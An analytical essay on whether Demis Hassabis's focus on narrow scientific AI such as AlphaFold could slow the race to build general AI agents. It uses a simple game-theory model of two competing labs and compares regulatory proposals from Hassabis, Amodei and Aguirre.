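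Narrow systems might have reached some of these results, but probably later. Proving theorems fits Hassabis's conditions well because the space of possible proofs is enormous and a program like Lean can check whether a proof is correct. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned to write proofs in Lean, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A much stronger version might have needed no knowledge of people or computer security. But research mathematics draws on ideas scattered across a huge literature, and general models learn these ideas by training on it.

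The comparison isn't quite fair to narrow AI either. After ChatGPT, the labs put most of their money and talent into general models, so nobody knows what a similar effort on specialised provers would have achieved.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for general models, because a computer can check the answer without waiting for clinical results. Forecasters and structural biologists still rely on specialised systems for their hardest predictions. Hassabis talks most about cures and clean energy, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is only indirect evidence that general AI would deliver these sooner. It does show that general AI can contribute original reasoning, which choosing a drug target seems to need.

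### When agents use the tools

Isomorphic is no longer a clear example of narrow scientific AI. In its November announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) describes combining IsoDDE's models with "powerful proprietary agents" that reason about biological systems. Its president, Max Jaderberg, goes further in Air Street Press' *From move 37 to drug design*, an investor's account of a talk, where he describes AI models as scientists in their own right rather than tools for scientists.

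The announcement doesn't specify how general these agents are. An agent trained only on molecular data and able only to run simulations would fit Hassabis's plan, but one built on a frontier language model would not, because a lab would first have to build the kind of system he wanted to develop slowly. If Isomorphic's first successful drug depends on an agent built on a frontier model, it will be poor evidence that the world could have had the cures without the race.

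The plan can still work without general agents if scientists choose the targets, run the models, read the literature and decide what to try next, as AlphaFold's users have done since 2021. The narrow systems then make each scientist faster, but the number of good ideas still depends on how many good scientists there are.

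## Would putting science first slow the race to build agents?

Cures and better hurricane forecasts would slow the race only if they changed what AI companies do next, which seems doubtful. A lab that focuses on science may fall behind rivals that don't. Research on narrow systems also helps labs build general ones. And agents are so useful that companies will want to build them no matter how good scientific tools become.

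### Rivals that won't wait

Hassabis says the release of one chatbot was enough to pull several cautious labs into a race. In February 2026, he explained the business logic in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), saying, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will."

A month earlier, on a World Economic Forum panel at Davos, Hassabis said a "slightly slower pace" might be good so that society could get AI right, but that this would need coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline for AGI, then five to ten years, to his own of one or two. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. Amodei answered that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard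 to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which he said would leave the race between him and Hassabis. He was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out.

That confidence is hard to share given the history of the race. Google rushed to build its own chatbot in response to OpenAI's ChatGPT, and both companies are American. Rivalry with China makes a slowdown harder to arrange, but companies in one country can race each other without it.

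In his other Davos interview, Hassabis gave a conditional yes to a pause but added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least minimum standards. The journalist Robert Wright, quoted in New Savanna, replied that this is easy to say, since nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon. Wright has a point, though any agreement has to start with someone offering to stop if the others do. Hassabis's offer would be more useful if he had also said who should check that everyone had stopped.

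Hassabis was more relaxed about delays that nobody has to negotiate. When shortages of memory chips were holding AI back, he said "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast", according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. A shortage affects every lab, so none has to trust the others to slow down.

### A game with two labs

A simple game shows how large an effect income from science would need to have to slow the race. Two labs each decide whether to wait or to race towards general agents. The table gives one lab's payoffs, using illustrative numbers.

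| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab waits** | 3 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 5 | 1 |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, racing gets the lab 5 instead of 3, and if the rival races, it gets 1 instead of 0. So both labs race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a lab earns an extra r from science, but only if it waits. Waiting then pays 3 + r if the rival waits and r if the rival races. For waiting to be better in both cases, 3 + r must exceed 5 and r must exceed 1, so r must be more than 2, which is the difference between the payoffs from racing alone and waiting together.

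If r is between 1 and 2, a lab does best to wait when its rival races and to race when its rival waits. So one lab would still race towards AGI while the other did science and built systems like AlphaFold. With r at 1.5, the racing lab gets 5 and the other gets 1.5.

If a racing lab can also earn the scientific income r, then r adds the same amount to all four payoffs and doesn't change which choice is better. Google is close to this case. Fortune's *Google’s AI boss made OpenAI issue code red* (2026) describes Hassabis and his companies as using AI to cure cancer and building "universal agents" at the same time. But science and agent-building compete for researchers and computing power, so a racing lab might earn only a share s of the scientific income. In that case, r must exceed 2/(1 − s) for waiting to be the better choice whatever the rival does. That threshold is 4 if the racing lab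 earns half of r, and 20 if it earns 90%.

Labs also deal with each other more than once, which gives them a reason to behave. Suppose each lab waits for as long as the other does, but races forever after if the other breaks the truce. If q is the chance of another round, the truce holds when

3/(1 − q) ≥ 5 + q/(1 − q),

which means that q must be at least one half. A truce is therefore easiest to keep while AGI seems far away. It gets harder as labs come to believe that AGI is two or three years off and that the first to build it will win for good. The labs also have to be able to see when a rival has started racing.

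### What general AI gets from narrow science

The game treats science and racing as separate activities, but Hassabis has never separated them. He told Patel that applications "battle test" a lab's ideas for AGI. He also thinks AlphaGo, which could only play Go, inspired many others to see that such systems were "ready to scale". He wanted to give large language models planning like that of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, so that they could make concrete plans and pursue goals in the world. In 2026 he told Abram that nobody had fully worked out how to do this. If someone does, a general agent will plan using a method that DeepMind developed on board games.

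Other narrow systems could make general AI cheaper to train. AlphaTensor looks for faster ways to do the matrix multiplication that neural networks depend on, and AlphaChip designs computer chip layouts. Hassabis told Abram that making matrix multiplication 5% faster would save a huge amount when companies spend tens of billions of dollars on training. On a bill of $20 billion, it could save up to $1 billion, which a lab in a race would probably spend on more training. He gave 5% as an example of a small gain, and AlphaTensor may not have achieved it in practice.

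AlphaFold is less useful for building general AI. Its attention mechanism came from language research, and the part that turns its tables into a shape is of little use for anything but molecules. Its makers' skills transfer more easily. By August 2026, John Jumper and two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, had left for Anthropic, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). They may continue to work on science there.

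So a funder who wants to delay AGI should choose carefully which narrow systems to support. Protein and weather prediction seem fairly safe. Chip design, faster training and general planning methods are narrow too, but progress in them directly speeds up the race to build agents. Hassabis's phrase "many types of AlphaFolds" doesn't distinguish these from the safer kinds, and DeepMind has worked on all of them.

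Success in medicine might also speed up the race by making AI more popular. When Minton Beddoes asked Hassabis at Davos about the risk of a public backlash, he replied that the industry should do more work that is unequivocally good for the world, like AlphaFold, and demonstrate the benefits instead of just talking about them. By October he thought that curing serious diseases was the best way to win over a fearful public, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. He may be right, and the cures would help patients whatever the motive. But public fear is one of the few things that could push governments to slow AI down, and a company that had just cured a cancer would find it easier to get permission for its next data centre.

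These effects are all hard to measure. General AI now has so much funding of its own that it would probably advance almost as fast without any help from AlphaFold. Still, the spillovers make it unlikely that work on narrow scientific AI would slow general AI down.

### Why companies build agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that customers will prefer agents, which do the whole job, to tools, which leave the decisions to slow and expensive people. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to gather and which calculations to run.

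Hassabis agrees with much of this. He told Abram that we want agents that complete entire tasks "because they'll be very useful". He had told Patel that systems like AlphaZero are active learners, since what they decide to do next determines what they learn from. In May 2026 he called current agents a "practice run" for AGI, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

Market developments have mostly supported Branwen's view. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that from the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals moved ahead on coding and agents. Programming tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code then became the basis for products anyone could use, including Cowork, which lets office workers hand over multi-step jobs like organising files. By August 2026 Google's models were well behind on tests of coding agents, and its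 next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three deadlines. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding and agents. Three engineers, speaking anonymously, blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritise coding. Nolan reports no complaints about time spent on science.

People want agents, even unreliable ones. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users can give access to their email and calendars, attracted a lot of attention. Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, called it useful but brittle, and warned that it gave hackers more to attack.

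All this evidence concerns general models. Nobody has had much reason to turn AlphaFold itself into an agent, because biologists only want a structure from it. Companies instead build agents that use such tools, as Isomorphic has done. So narrow tools can stay narrow, which helps Hassabis's plan, but they don't meet the demand for agents that write code or answer email.

The labs are among those who want agents most, since agents can help with AI research. In 2024 Patel asked Hassabis whether AGI would speed up that research. Hassabis thought it might, and said it partly depended on what society decided to use the first such systems for. A blogger who took notes on the interview asked how society would choose not to use them for AI research.

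The labs started using AI to build AI because it helped them, and society was never really asked. More success in biology would not have given them a reason to stop. By January 2026 Hassabis was talking at Davos about "this self-improvement loop that we're all working on". In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that frontier models were beginning to automate research, although people still chose the goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing.

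### The reshuffle at Google

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He still leads Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations, including Gemini, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

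Hassabis gave no hint that he was leaving in protest, and his departure doesn't show that he chose science over the race. In his memo to staff in Pichai and Hassabis, he said that he wanted time for "the big picture" and would do more at Isomorphic. But he was also excited about Gemini 4 in that memo, and he continues to advise the people who build it.

Other explanations fit at least as well. Some engineers told Nolan that Google was moving power from London to its California headquarters after a bad year, but a spokesperson disputed this. Peers argued in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. If so, Hassabis had stepped back from the race some time before his title changed.

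The move is better evidence about Google than about Hassabis. Pichai told staff that the company had to "accelerate all this work" at the frontier while also shaping the future of AGI and science, and that the changes would "enable us to do both". This is the version of the game in which r changes nothing, since Google kept racing while giving its best-known advocate of science more time for it.

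### What Hassabis proposes

Hassabis says no company can end the race alone. He calls himself a pragmatist who has to work in the world as it is, but he still hopes for a CERN-like effort on the last steps to AGI, with philosophers, economists and social scientists as well as engineers. Minton Beddoes said at Davos that such an organisation was "a million years from where we are". The comparison with CERN is also slightly optimistic about cooperation. Physicists share a particle collider because few countries could afford one alone, and its discoveries have little immediate commercial value, whereas AI companies can pay for their own data centres and sell the results.

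Hassabis set out a more practical plan in his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He calls for urgent action and writes that progress is "outpacing our understanding of the technology". He thinks people could solve the technical problems if they gave themselves enough time, but that they aren't currently allowing that time.

Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as frontier-class. Labs would submit these models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and for signs that an agent deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every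 quarter. Submission would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its maker could release it in the US market. Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have the body running by the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)).

The plan would somewhat favour narrow science, because it would exempt models below the frontier. A system that only predicts protein structures would probably not count as frontier-class, so its makers could carry on while the makers of general agents waited for their results.

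But the plan has a large gap as a way of slowing the race. The tests come before release, so a lab could use an untested model internally for months to help build the next one. The rules would apply to foreign models in the US market but not to a Chinese model that people use only in China. Hassabis says the body could coordinate a slowdown in development "if deemed necessary", but he doesn't say what finding would trigger it, and no other part of the plan deals with pace.

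By October he was stressing the dangers of regulation. At an AI summit he called for a balance between regulation and opportunity, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). About a week later he warned that wrong regulation is worse than none. In 程's version, he said it was completely wrong to regulate something that people don't yet fully understand. In July he had given that same lack of understanding as his reason for urgent action.

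One can partly reconcile the two. Hassabis dislikes fixed laws and wants technical experts who can change their tests as models change, which he called "fleet-footed" regulation at Stanford Graduate School of Business in June. He also has a reason to worry about bad rules, since in the game a rule that binds only one of the labs leaves it waiting alone with a payoff of 0. But he expects AGI within three years, and the labs may not understand their systems well enough to satisfy him by then. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, had taken the opposite view in September: "The sooner [it is regulated], the better."

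### Rules that bind everyone

A penalty for racing can work where a reward for science fails. Suppose racing costs a lab c in fines or lost sales. If c exceeds 2, the lab does better to wait whatever its rival does. The threshold is the same for the reward r, but a lab can collect r and race anyway, as Google does, whereas a lab that races incurs c even if it also does good science.

Governments have already shown that they can make labs wait. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company negotiated for two and a half weeks to get them released. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call" and that Washington needed something sturdier than improvised orders. His complaint about the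 method is fair, but the order delayed two leading labs within weeks, which years of talk about coordination had not done. The delay applied only to releases, and labs could still develop their next models.

Amodei wants a stronger regulator than Hassabis does. He has proposed a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. This would give the government the final word, but an agency that only blocks releases would leave the same gap as Hassabis's standards body.

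Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, goes much further in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants governments to stop anyone from building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, mainly by limiting the computing power developers can use and making them liable for harm. Developers could still build powerful tool AI. AlphaFold would be well within his rules because it is neither general nor autonomous.

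Aguirre and Hassabis would encourage many of the same scientific systems, but Hassabis wants to build AGI carefully, while Aguirre wants to prevent it from being built. Aguirre's limits also apply during development, so a lab couldn't avoid them by not releasing a model.

The obvious difficulty is China, because Aguirre's plan needs the kind of agreement that Amodei considers very hard to enforce. The plan is helped by the fact that large data centres are much easier to find and count than ideas or lines of code. Amodei's proposed ban on chip sales relies on the same fact, but it would give American labs a longer lead, which they could use to work on safety or simply to race each other, and it would give China another reason to catch up. A limit on computing power would have to apply to American labs too, which makes it fairer but also harder to get through Congress.

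Narrow scientific AI is more useful in such an agreement than in the game. A government that restricts general agents has to tell voters what they will get instead, and working cures would be a good answer. This part of Hassabis's plan seems right, but something else has to make the labs develop AGI more slowly.
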